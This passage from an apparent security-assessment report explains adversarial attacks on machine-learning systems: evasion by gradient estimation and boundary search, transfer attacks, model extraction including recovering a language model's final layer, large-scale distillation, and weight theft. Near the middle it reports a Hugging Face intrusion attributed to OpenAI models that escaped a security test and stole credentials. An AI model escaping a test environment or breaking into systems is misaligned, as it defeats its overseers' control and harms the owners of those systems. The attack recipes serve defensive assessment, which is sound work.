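2. Raise the amount by 1. The score becomes 0.8, so the weight is 0.5.
3. Restore the amount and raise the account age by 1. The score becomes −0.7, so the weight is −1.
4. Restore the age and raise the number of recent payments by 1. The score becomes 2.3, so the weight is 2.

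The attacker now has the same weights as the former employee and can make the same change. Only very coarse rounding of the scores would prevent this. Rounded to whole numbers, the four scores are 0, 1, −1 and 2, from which the attacker would estimate weights of 1, −1 and 2. The first estimate is wrong, but all three signs are right, and the attack uses only the signs.

A neural network's gradient is much harder to measure, because it holds only near one input and each input has far more values. In the ZOO attack, Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimated each entry of the gradient by querying the model with the corresponding input value slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and comparing the scores. An image for the Inception-v3 classifier has 268,203 values, so a full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. They made the attack practical by updating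 a few pixels at a time, starting with those that matter most.

Later methods need far fewer queries, as described in the section on access in use. They usually don't measure each pixel separately. Some change many pixels at once, keep the change if the score moves in the right direction and otherwise try another.

### Searching for the boundary with answers alone

If the bank returns only "blocked" or "approved", the attacker usually learns nothing from small changes. At a score of 0.3, the answer stays the same whether the amount rises or falls by 0.1. The attacker first has to find the boundary, where a tiny change alters the answer.

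Lowering the number of recent payments by 1 would bring the score down to −1.7, so the bank would approve the payment. Somewhere along that line, which is one unit long, the answer changes, and in a linear model it changes only once. The attacker can find the place by repeated halving:

1. Lower the input by 0.5. The bank approves the payment, so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. Lower it by 0.25 instead. The bank approves again, so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.25.
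3. Lower it by 0.125. The bank blocks the payment, so the boundary lies between 0.125 and 0.25.

Ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.001. The true value is 0.15. Similar searches show that the account age would have to rise by 0.3, or the amount fall by 0.6. The size of each weight is the starting score divided by the corresponding distance. The attacker doesn't know the starting score, so can't calculate the sizes, but can tell that the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4 and which direction lowers each input's contribution. This takes 30 queries, plus a few to find which way to search. An attacker who could see the scores needed four.

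With many inputs, searching along each one would take too long. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, combined the search with random sampling. Their attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, for example an image buried in noise, and works back towards the original:

1. Use repeated halving to find a point on the boundary between the wrong input and the original.
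2. Make about 100 tiny random changes at that point and record which ones keep the answer wrong.
3. Average the changes, counting those that failed as negative. The result points roughly along the gradient.
4. Move in that direction, taking a shorter step if the answer becomes right again.
5. Return to step 1, with more random changes in each round.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, HopSkipJumpAttack needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries per image to make changes about as small as those of white-box attacks. The comparison slightly favors HopSkipJumpAttack because it could produce any wrong answer, while the white-box attacks had to produce a particular one. When HopSkipJumpAttack also had to produce a particular wrong answer, it couldn't match them within 25,000 queries.

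Whether 15,000 queries is a lot depends on the system. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright noted that Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so the attack would take about eight minutes, whereas ZOO's basic method would take almost five hours to estimate one full gradient. But they pointed out that a provider could treat a burst of nearly identical queries as a sign of fraud.

More detailed answers don't always lead to a better attack. Suya and colleagues studied services that return scores for only the few most likely labels. They adapted an attack designed for complete scores. The adapted attack did better than earlier ones in this setting, but worse than existing attacks that use only the final label. An attacker who sees the partial scores can ignore them and use the label. An assessor should therefore consider every technique the attacker's knowledge allows, including those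 that use only part of it.

### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker who can't query the model before the attack can train a surrogate, use its gradients to craft an input and try that input on the real model. Wang and colleagues treat this transfer attack as a third type of black-box attack, alongside score-based and decision-based ones, while Chen, Jordan and Wainwright class it as decision-based. The separate category is more useful for an assessment because a transfer attack may need no queries before the real attempt.

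Suppose the criminal trains a surrogate on data from another bank and gets weights of 0.4, −0.7 and 1.5. All three differ from the real weights but have the same signs, so an attack prepared on the surrogate makes the same changes as before and succeeds.

Now suppose the other bank sees a lot of fraud in very small payments, so the surrogate's weight for the amount is negative. The attacker therefore raises the amount by 0.1 instead of lowering it. The real score falls by only 0.25, to 0.05, and the bank blocks the payment. With changes of 0.13, the same mistaken attack would succeed, because the other two inputs would lower the score enough despite the error. An attacker can compensate for a poor surrogate by making larger changes, if nobody notices them. For the same reason, a published transfer rate is hard to interpret without the size of the change allowed.

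Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target already is and how complex the surrogate is. The attack method also matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to prepare images, altering each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and tested them on other classifiers.

| Method | ResNet-50 itself | Inception-v3 | A vision transformer |
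|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten gradient-sign steps | 99.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| GRA, a newer method | 97.5% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

The ten-step method works far better than the single-step method on the model it was prepared for, but worse on the others. It fits its changes so closely to one model's gradients that they lose their effect elsewhere. GRA scores about two points lower than the ten-step method on ResNet-50 but much higher on the other models, even the vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different. Testing with only the ten-step method would have wrongly suggested that the transformer was safe from transfer attacks.

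These figures slightly overstate the attackers' success, because they also count images that a model would have misclassified anyway.

### RAND's experiment with five levels of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. The network classified 73% of unaltered test images correctly. They then attacked it five times with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker different knowledge each time.

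The attacker could alter every pixel digitally and used 10,000 images that the target had not been trained on. The attacker prepared these images on a surrogate model in every case except the white-box one. When the attacker did not know the target's architecture, the surrogate had a different one.

| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 65 points | 8% |
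| The training data and the architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| The training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| The architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

The attacker with the least knowledge still achieved 85% of the white-box attacker's effect. The model was close to useless in every case, given that random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. Compared with having neither the training data nor the architecture, having the training data alone added 2 points and having the architecture alone added 3, but having both added 8.

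To check whether the surrogate had simply been trained on very similar images, the researchers heavily blurred the surrogate's training data and repeated the attack by the least informed attacker. The attack then reduced the target's accuracy to 20% instead of 18%, so the blurring made it only slightly less effective. They suggest that CIFAR-10 images may be so alike that almost any surrogate ends up close to the target.

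Zhang and colleagues advise the Defense Department to prioritize protecting parameters and training data. Their results support this only weakly, since knowing the architecture helped the attacker about as much as knowing the data. They acknowledge that revealing such details gave the attacker a minor advantage, and that owners should weigh this against the drawbacks of secrecy. An attacker without the training data must also spend time and money collecting and labeling a replacement, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

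They also tried two defenses that rely on denying the attacker knowledge. In the first, an owner could divide the training data among several models, deploy one and replace it if somebody steals its weights. But each model learns from less data. With three models, accuracy under the least informed attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second defense, shuffling the pixels in a secret way before they reach the model, made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's own accuracy by 20%.

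The experiment tested only one small, undefended model against one simple attack. There is only one figure for each level, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance in training. The report also describes the network's size inconsistently, as 64 hidden layers in one place and three layers in another. Zhang and colleagues say that results will vary from case to case and recommend similar tests on the models the department uses.

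*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that predict a range of likely values instead of a label. An attacker who knew the training data but not the architecture did almost as well as one with full knowledge. Having only a third of the data weakened the attack less than one might expect. In one test, an attacker who knew just the seven most useful of eleven features did better than the attacker with full knowledge, presumably because attack methods only approximate the best possible change to the input.

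### Defended and larger models

Partial knowledge helps an attacker much less when developers have prepared the model for attacks. The most common preparation is adversarial training, which means generating altered inputs and training the model to answer them correctly. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on image classifiers with and without adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, a quarter of what Wang and colleagues allowed.

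The best transfer attack changed an undefended ResNet-50's answer on about 90% of images. The table gives the results for two adversarially trained models, the second nearly eight times as large as the first.

| What the attacker had | ResNet-50, 26 million parameters | Swin-L, 197 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Scores from queries | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Answers from queries | 4.3% | 1.7% |
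| A surrogate, no queries | 2.9% | 1.1% |

In RAND's experiment, the attacker with only a surrogate achieved 85% of the white-box attacker's effect. For the defended models here, the proportion is about 7% for ResNet-50 and 4% for Swin-L. An assessor who applied RAND's result to a defended model would greatly overestimate what an outsider could do, and one who applied these results to an undefended model would underestimate it.

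Djilani and colleagues compared larger and smaller models with the same type of defense. The larger models usually resisted white-box attacks better, but size made little difference against black-box attacks.

The low transfer rates also depend on the attacker not knowing about the defense, or not acting on that knowledge. All the surrogates used for the table had ordinary training. With adversarially trained surrogates, the success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with some queries, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% against Swin-L. One of these surrogates was a smaller model trained by the same team and in the same way as Swin-L, so this attacker knew a good deal about the target. Against the undefended ResNet-50, the adversarially trained surrogates lowered the attacks' success rates by 35 points on average. Just knowing whether a model has had adversarial training therefore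 helps an attacker choose the right surrogate.

Other defenses fail against better attack methods even when the attacker has no such knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested HGD, which tries to remove an attacker's changes from an image before the model classifies it. The target misclassified 5.9% of images attacked with the ten-step method and 73.6% of those attacked with GRA. Wang and colleagues allowed larger changes than Djilani and colleagues did, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly, but the amount of change was the same for both methods in Wang's test.

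These models are still small compared with current language models. The best recent evidence on language models concerns attackers who know the defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 defenses against forbidden requests and prompt injection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defenses had first reported attack success rates near zero.

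### Why assessors test against full knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rely on very strong assumptions. They recommend studying these attacks mainly to learn how a system would fare against a worst-case attacker and whether its defenses work. The survey of membership inference, however, calls the white-box scenario impractical for simulating real attacks, and Zhang and colleagues expect a real attacker's knowledge to fall between the extremes.

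Worst-case testing is worthwhile even if such attackers are rare, partly because a weaker test is hard to interpret. If an attack built on a tester's surrogate fails to fool the model, the model may be robust or the surrogate may be poor. The BASES attack, for example, seemed almost harmless against Swin-L until the researchers changed its surrogates. A tester who has the model's weights doesn't have to guess what a better-prepared outsider would have built.

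Secrecy can also end without the owner noticing. A bank that has used a detector for years can't rule out that a former employee kept a copy of the weights or that a supplier lost one.

Knowledge of the defenses matters as much as knowledge of the model. Suppose the bank adds a filter that rejects any payment where the input for the number of recent payments is more than 0.05 below the customer's usual level. The original attack, which lowers that input by 0.1, fails every time, and a tester who tried nothing else would report that the filter works. An attacker who knew about the filter would lower that input by 0.05 and move the other two inputs by 0.14 each. The score would fall by 0.31, just enough for the bank to approve the payment.

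Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defenses that passed their developers' tests and then failed against adaptive attacks, including 10 methods for detecting altered inputs and 13 other published defenses. They want developers to design new attacks for each defense instead of running a standard set.

Even so, a tester with full knowledge can miss an attack that a less informed attacker would find, because some defenses hide the gradient without moving the boundary. If the bank's model replaced its score with 1 for "blocked" or 0 for "approved", the gradient would be zero almost everywhere, and the fast gradient sign method would have no direction to follow. The attacker who searches by halving would still find the boundary in ten queries, because that method doesn't use the gradient. Partly for this reason, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright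 suggest their own attack as a simple first check on new defenses.

A model's rank for resistance to white-box attacks may not reflect its resistance to black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested a system that combined an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. It ranked second on a public leaderboard for white-box resistance, yet several black-box attacks worked better on it than on models ranked far lower. This was probably because the ordinary model resembled the attackers' surrogate models.

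The most informative assessment therefore includes tests with full knowledge and tests with only the knowledge the assessor expects a real attacker to have. The gap between the results shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. For the defended ResNet-50, full knowledge raised the attack's success rate from 2.9% to 43.8%. An owner who bases a risk rating on the lower figure has to protect the weights, and any close copy of them, well enough to justify that rating.

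### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, notes that usually only internal teams have white-box knowledge, but that open-source models are particularly susceptible to white-box attacks. If a company uses an open-weight model, the assessor should assume that an attacker who learns which model it is also has its architecture and every parameter.

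Downloading a model gives an attacker what Bitton and colleagues call model knowledge. This falls short of perfect knowledge because the developer may not have published the training data. Their table of techniques lists perfect knowledge as a requirement for computing gradients, which is stricter than necessary. In the fraud example, the attacker needed only the three weights and no knowledge of the payments the bank had learned them from. An assessor who followed the table would wrongly conclude that a downloaded model doesn't allow a gradient attack. The missing data matters more for privacy attacks, where the attacker is trying to recover it.

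Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the result private. An attacker who knows the original model then has an unusually good surrogate for the private one. If the public weights were 0.5, −1 and 2 and fine-tuning changed them to 0.6, −0.9 and 2.1, the signs would be the same, and an attack prepared on the public model would lower the private model's score by 0.36. More extensive fine-tuning could make the two models less similar, so the company should test how well attacks on the original work against its own version.

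Open weights also let an attacker practice on a private copy, where no provider will see the queries, limit them or close the account. The company may see only the final attempt. A test that gives the attacker only a few queries would therefore not represent the risk, because the attacker can do most of the work beforehand.

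## How attackers gain knowledge and access they lacked

Attackers can use what they learn or reach to gain further knowledge and access. For example, a criminal who starts with one stolen card may end up with a working copy of a bank's fraud detector. An assessor therefore has to record what an attacker knows and can access at the start, then work out what each gain could lead to.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe four grades of read access to an asset, such as a model's weights. From highest to lowest, an attacker can read the whole asset, read part of it, infer its properties from how the system behaves, or observe only that the system uses it and how often. An attacker can move to a higher grade, for example by inferring enough about an asset to reconstruct part of it. Control over one asset can also give an attacker some control over another, though usually less. For example, someone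 who can change the training data at will can influence the model but can't choose its weights.

| Route | What the attacker may gain | Controls that help |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents and conversations | The supplier, architecture or features | Checking what staff publish and discuss |
| Identifying the model behind a product | Every weight, if the model is public | Private fine-tuning, which helps only partly |
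| Extraction through queries | A copy of the behavior, or some of the weights | Less detailed outputs, query limits, identity checks |
| Intrusion or insider help | Data, code, passwords, write access | Fewer permissions, separate accounts |
| Theft of the weights | The exact model | Restricted storage, limits on outgoing data |

### Documents and conversations

Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker has to do reconnaissance before building an attack, to learn what the target system can do and how it works. The attacker may get much of this information for free. A bank's job advertisement might name the software its data scientists use, and an engineer might explain in a conference talk which features catch the most fraud.

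Outsiders can sometimes work out facts that developers withhold. When developers stopped publishing the sizes of their language models, outsiders estimated the sizes by comparing the models' benchmark scores with the scores of models whose sizes were public.

Know-how is especially hard to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Unlike weights, which sit in a file, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report lists 44 ways for attackers to get it and concludes that practical steps can reduce the risk substantially. The bank could start by telling fewer people the exact features and thresholds. Its engineers need to know them, but its call center staff probably don't.

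How much a leaked detail helps an attacker depends on what else they can learn from it. Knowing that the bank uses a neural network helps only a little, but knowing the name of an open-weight model lets the attacker obtain all of that model's parameters.

### Identifying the model behind a product

A company may sell an email assistant under its own brand without saying whose model it runs on, but attackers can often identify the model by asking the assistant questions. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models offered as cloud services, describes a tool called LLMmap that sends carefully chosen prompts and identifies the model from its answers. LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy in eight interactions, even when the application added its own instructions or retrieved documents.

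A limit of 100 queries a day would not stop an attack that needs eight. If the model turns out to be closed, the attacker doesn't get its weights but can still open an account with the provider and practice on the same model without alerting the company that sells the assistant. A new or heavily fine-tuned model might be harder to recognize, because the tool has to match the answers to a known version.

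A model's response time can also reveal information. Many providers save the work of processing the start of a prompt so they can answer later prompts with the same start faster. Zhou and colleagues cite a late-2024 audit of 17 commercial services that detected this caching at eight, seven of which shared the saved work between customers. A customer who received an unusually fast answer could therefore infer that another had recently sent a prompt with the same start. The auditors also used timing to infer the general architecture of one of OpenAI's models. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents the leak between customers but loses much of the speed gain.

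### Copying a model through queries

Someone who extracts a model may copy its behavior, some of its parameters or, in simple cases, all of them. Four queries were enough to read every weight of the three-input fraud detector. For large neural networks, copying the behavior is much more practical:

1. Collect or generate inputs like those the target normally receives.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
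3. Train a new model on these pairs until it gives similar answers.
4. Compute the new model's gradients and use them to prepare an attack.
5. Try the attack on the target.

Only the second and fifth steps involve the target. An attacker who started with only query access now has a surrogate, and can test thousands of attacks on it without the owner seeing any of them. Those attacks work on the target only if they transfer, so a closer copy is more useful, as the tests on defended image classifiers showed.

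*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims of copying a model, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy does the job well, while a faithful copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Suppose the bank's detector wrongly approves small fraudulent payments to new merchants. A rival bank would prefer a copy without that flaw, but a criminal needs the copy to reproduce it.

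How well an attacker can copy a language model depends partly on how much of its ability they want. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that imitation mostly captured a model's style, and rarely its factual knowledge or abilities. But *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on trapping people who copy models, cites an experiment in which the copy beat the original on certain benchmarks. The two results are compatible because copying one narrow skill is easier than copying everything a large model can do, and an attacker preparing an evasion may need only the narrow skill.

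An attacker can sometimes use an existing public model as the surrogate instead of copying the target. GCG's inventors, for example, used open models to compute text that defeats a model's restrictions. According to Zhou and colleagues, that text then worked on GPT-3.5 in 86.6% of cases and on GPT-4 in 46.9%, though both models are now old.

### Extracting one layer of a commercial language model

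Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that queries could also reveal exact weights of commercial language models. To choose the next token, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Its last layer does this with a much shorter list of internal numbers:

logits = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of h internal numbers that the model computes from it, and W is the table of weights in the last layer. In one version of the LLaMA model, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the 32,000 logits can't vary independently. In a model with two internal numbers, a and b, the logits of three tokens might be a, b and a + b. Anyone who noticed the pattern could calculate the third logit from the first two for any prompt.

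The attack uses this limit as follows:

1. Send many different prompts and record the full list of logits for each.
2. Count how many of the lists are independent, meaning that they aren't just combinations of the others. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches h and then stops. For one open model it stopped at 2,048, the correct value.
3. Use a standard matrix calculation (singular value decomposition) to recover W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

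Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, but OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's logit. The researchers used the bias to push four unlikely tokens into the top five, alongside a token that was already there. They then corrected for the bias and compared the log probabilities to learn how the four tokens' logits differed from the fifth token's. Repeating this for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, four at a time, takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

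| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that the sizes were right. To protect the weights, the researchers chose not to recover the full layer of the two larger models.

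The attack recovered only one layer, far less than the whole model. In LLaMA, the equivalent layer holds about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the others. The layer alone would not have let anyone compute the full model's gradients. The attack mattered mainly because two minor options that the providers had added for customers' convenience were enough to reveal exact parameters for a few dollars.

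OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log probabilities would not have been enough. Customers who could set the bias could raise a token's logit until the model chose that token, which would reveal how far its logit was below the highest one. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed with log probabilities. Removing the bias option would stop the attack, but customers use it to control the model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of those uses.

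Researchers have since extracted more information about models but have not exactly recovered a whole commercial one. The exact methods in Zhou and colleagues' November 2026 review recover only particular layers or dimensions. One of them can also detect when a provider has updated its model.

Providers also have to protect reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that some models write before answering, because someone copying a model can learn more from the steps than from the answer alone. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers at the company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let them move these traces between models. The flaw could have made copying cheaper.

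### Distillation on a large scale

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers often do it with their own models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

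According to the agencies, the companies hid where their requests came from by using resellers known as "transfer stations". They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one. They also tested the answers to see whether a provider had deliberately made them worse.

Attackers can get around limits on individual accounts by spreading their queries across many accounts. Lawfare reports that Anthropic accused Chinese labs of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query can also be plausible alone, so a provider has to look for patterns in the traffic over time.

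Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the patterns the agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit. The agencies also want providers to check customers' identities more carefully, which makes each extra account harder to obtain. For suspected copiers, they suggest limiting the model's reasoning or switching to a weaker model without telling the customer. This would make the copied data less useful, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and might not know why.

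The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

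Other evidence supports part of the American account. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters story, describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Such documents confirm that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but an openly published project of this size is not evidence of fraudulent accounts or of billions of tokens. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

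Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. The same query could come from a permitted research project, a customer breaking the terms of use or a criminal building a surrogate. An assessor has to decide whether copying itself harms the system's owner, but doesn't have to settle the legal question. Copying probably does harm a company that sells access to a model, while for the bank the main danger is what a criminal could do with the copy.

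### Intrusion and insider help

An attacker can skip the queries by breaking into the computers where the model, its data or its code is stored. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that conventional flaws can serve as entry points for attacks on AI, and that attacks on AI can make a conventional break-in worse. An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far a small foothold can lead. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, it went as follows:

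1. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset to the site.
2. The dataset exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads, and ran code on one of the company's servers.
3. The intruder gained wider control of that machine and collected credentials stored there.
4. With these, the intruder reached other internal systems and stole more credentials.

The attack took a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that the intruder was a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test.

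An assessor who thought of an uploaded dataset only as a possible source of poisoning would have missed this path. The company could have limited the damage at the third step by keeping valuable credentials off any machine that handles strangers' files. Assessors use attack graphs partly because no one can check every such chain by hand in a large system.

An insider may start at the third or fourth step. A data scientist at the bank might already have the password for the feature store, and a criminal could bribe or trick that person into using it. If the bank used separate accounts for reading data, changing code and replacing models, one employee's help would give the criminal only one of these kinds of access.

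An attacker on the same server as a model can learn about its architecture even without access to its files. Carlini and colleagues cite research in which such an attacker recovered the sizes of a model's hidden layers.

### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights gives the attacker an exact copy of the model, so they don't have to rely on attacks transferring from a different model. A RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, summarized in Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, identified 38 routes, in nine categories, by which attackers could steal weights. Some use new software flaws, while others use known flaws that the owner hasn't fixed or previously stolen passwords. The report also assessed which routes would be open to attackers of different abilities, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states.

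Theft of a model's weights can be hard to notice. SecurityWeek points out that an intruder can copy them without altering the original, so a hash check would still pass.

Limits on outgoing data protect large models better than small ones. A language model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a transfer of that size could trigger an alarm. A ResNet-50 image classifier takes up about 100 megabytes, and a simple fraud detector could be small enough to attach to an email. For small models, the owner has to rely more on restricting who can open the file.

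Access control is also weaker when the model runs on a device the attacker possesses. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of model extraction, warns that the owner of a phone or smart appliance may be able to access the model's components directly. The manufacturer can encrypt the weights, but the device has to decrypt them to use them.

### When knowledge goes stale

Stolen knowledge can become outdated if the owner changes the system. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that finds and identifies military vehicles in radar images. When they simulated metal reflectors on the vehicles, the model's detection score fell from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the model to handle the reflectors, the score rose to 56%. They did not test whether larger reflectors would defeat the retrained model.

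The owner has to notice an attack before responding to it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that installing a software update takes hours, but say that detection time varies greatly, depending on luck and on how often people check the results.

Retraining a stolen model on the same data may not help much against the thief. In the experiment with five levels of knowledge, a surrogate with the target's architecture and training data was almost as useful to the attacker as an exact copy. If the owner retrained the model with the same architecture and data, the thief's copy would no longer be exact, but it would still be a surrogate of that quality.

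### Shelved models

In the shelved-models defense, the owner trains several models on separate parts of the data, deploys one, and replaces it with another if somebody steals its weights. Using separate data is meant to make the replacement less like the stolen model. The thief then has the weights of a model no longer in use, and attacks prepared on it may not transfer to the replacement.

But dividing the data weakened every model in Zhang and colleagues' test. Models that have seen fewer examples of each class are easier to fool, because smaller changes to an image can make them misclassify it. An owner who used the defense would therefore be more vulnerable to every outsider, even if no model was ever stolen. After a theft, the gain would be small: the replacement's accuracy under attack is 10–12%, compared with 8% for a single stolen model, and is no more than two points better than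 the 10% expected from retraining on the same data. Even these figures may overstate the benefit, because a real thief would know the stolen model's architecture, and the replacement would probably share it.

Zhang and colleagues consider shelving worthwhile only when theft is very likely. An owner with far more data than one model needs would lose less by dividing it among several models. The reserve models must also be stored separately, or an intruder could take them all at once. Since theft often goes unnoticed, the owner might never know when to use them.

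### Where secrecy fails

Keeping a system's training data and details secret has little downside when nobody outside the organization needs the information. A bank, for example, has no reason to publish the features its model uses.

Secrecy works less well for anything that affects the system's answers, because every user sees the answers. A company can leave its model's name out of the documentation, but LLMmap can still identify the model from its answers. Rounding or hiding scores removes some of the information attackers use, and query limits slow down collection of the rest. Neither prevents a patient attacker with many accounts from training a copy on the final answers.

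These controls also affect honest customers. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, in which 11 of 31 services gave answers that did not match those produced by the published weights. Customers can discover such differences only by sending many queries, and strict query limits would make that harder. A provider can exempt auditors whose identity it has checked.

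Some secrets are also harder to replace than a leaked password. If a former employee reveals which features catch the most fraud, the bank may have to keep using those features because nothing else works as well.

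## From parts, access and knowledge to a risk rating

A company that lists its system's parts, access points and likely attackers may find dozens of possible attacks, too many to deal with at once. Three published methods rate them. Bitton and colleagues asked experts which attacks are most serious and extended MulVAL, the program that works out an attacker's steps through a network. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) combines a questionnaire for the system's owner with success rates from published research. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang) bases its ratings on the safeguards that an assessor can see in a project's files.

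### Ranking attacks by expert comparison

Security teams score ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 with a system called CVSS. Bitton and colleagues wanted something similar for attacks on machine learning. They got the weights for their scores from eight experts, using the analytic hierarchy process, which replaces one long ranking with many small comparisons:

1. Group the attributes of an attack under four headings: what the attacker needs, the impact, how complex the attack is and how well it performs.
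2. Ask each expert to compare two attributes from the same group. One question was whether an attacker would find it harder to get data resembling the training set or to manipulate what a sensor records, and by how much.
3. Turn the answers into weights. If an expert thinks A is three times as hard to get as B, and B twice as hard as C, the weights are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1.
4. Check each expert's consistency. The expert in this example should also say that A is about six times as hard to get as C. Experts whose answers conflicted too much had to revise them.
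5. Average the weights across the experts and use them to score each attack.

The experts agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. They considered the deployed model's file the hardest thing for an attacker to reach, and thought access was generally harder to get than knowledge. They also gave more weight to what an attacker needs than to the damage the attack does.

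| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Model extraction through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only final answers | 7.9 |
| Evasion using confidence scores | 7.6 |
| Evasion by computing gradients | 6.9 |
| Poisoning by transfer | 6.3–6.8 |
| Poisoning by computing gradients | 5.6 |

Severity falls with each thing the attacker has to obtain. The evasion attack that uses confidence scores therefore rates as slightly less severe than the one that works without them, even though the scores make evasion easier. Poisoning also ranks low because it requires write access to the training data.

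That is reasonable for a general ranking, but it can mislead the owner of a particular system. Poisoning scored low because write access to training data is usually hard to get, but if a bank's contractors already have that access, the low score doesn't apply to them. The score for computing gradients is based on an attacker who has learned the model's parameters, which takes no effort if the model is public. An assessor therefore needs a second step that takes account of the actual system.

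### Tracing a path through the system

Bitton and colleagues used attack graphs for that step. An attack graph shows every route an attacker could take to a goal, given what is true of the system. The program MulVAL builds one from facts and rules. A fact might be that the web server has a flaw that lets outsiders run code on it. A rule lists conditions and what an attacker gains when all of them hold. The program applies the rules repeatedly, adding each gain to the facts, until it finds nothing new.

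The extension adds facts about machine learning, such as which data a model trains on and which computer stores it. It also adds a rule for each attack. Most of a rule's conditions are the knowledge and access the attack requires, but some concern the owner. For example, the rule for poisoning by transfer applies only if the owner keeps retraining the model.

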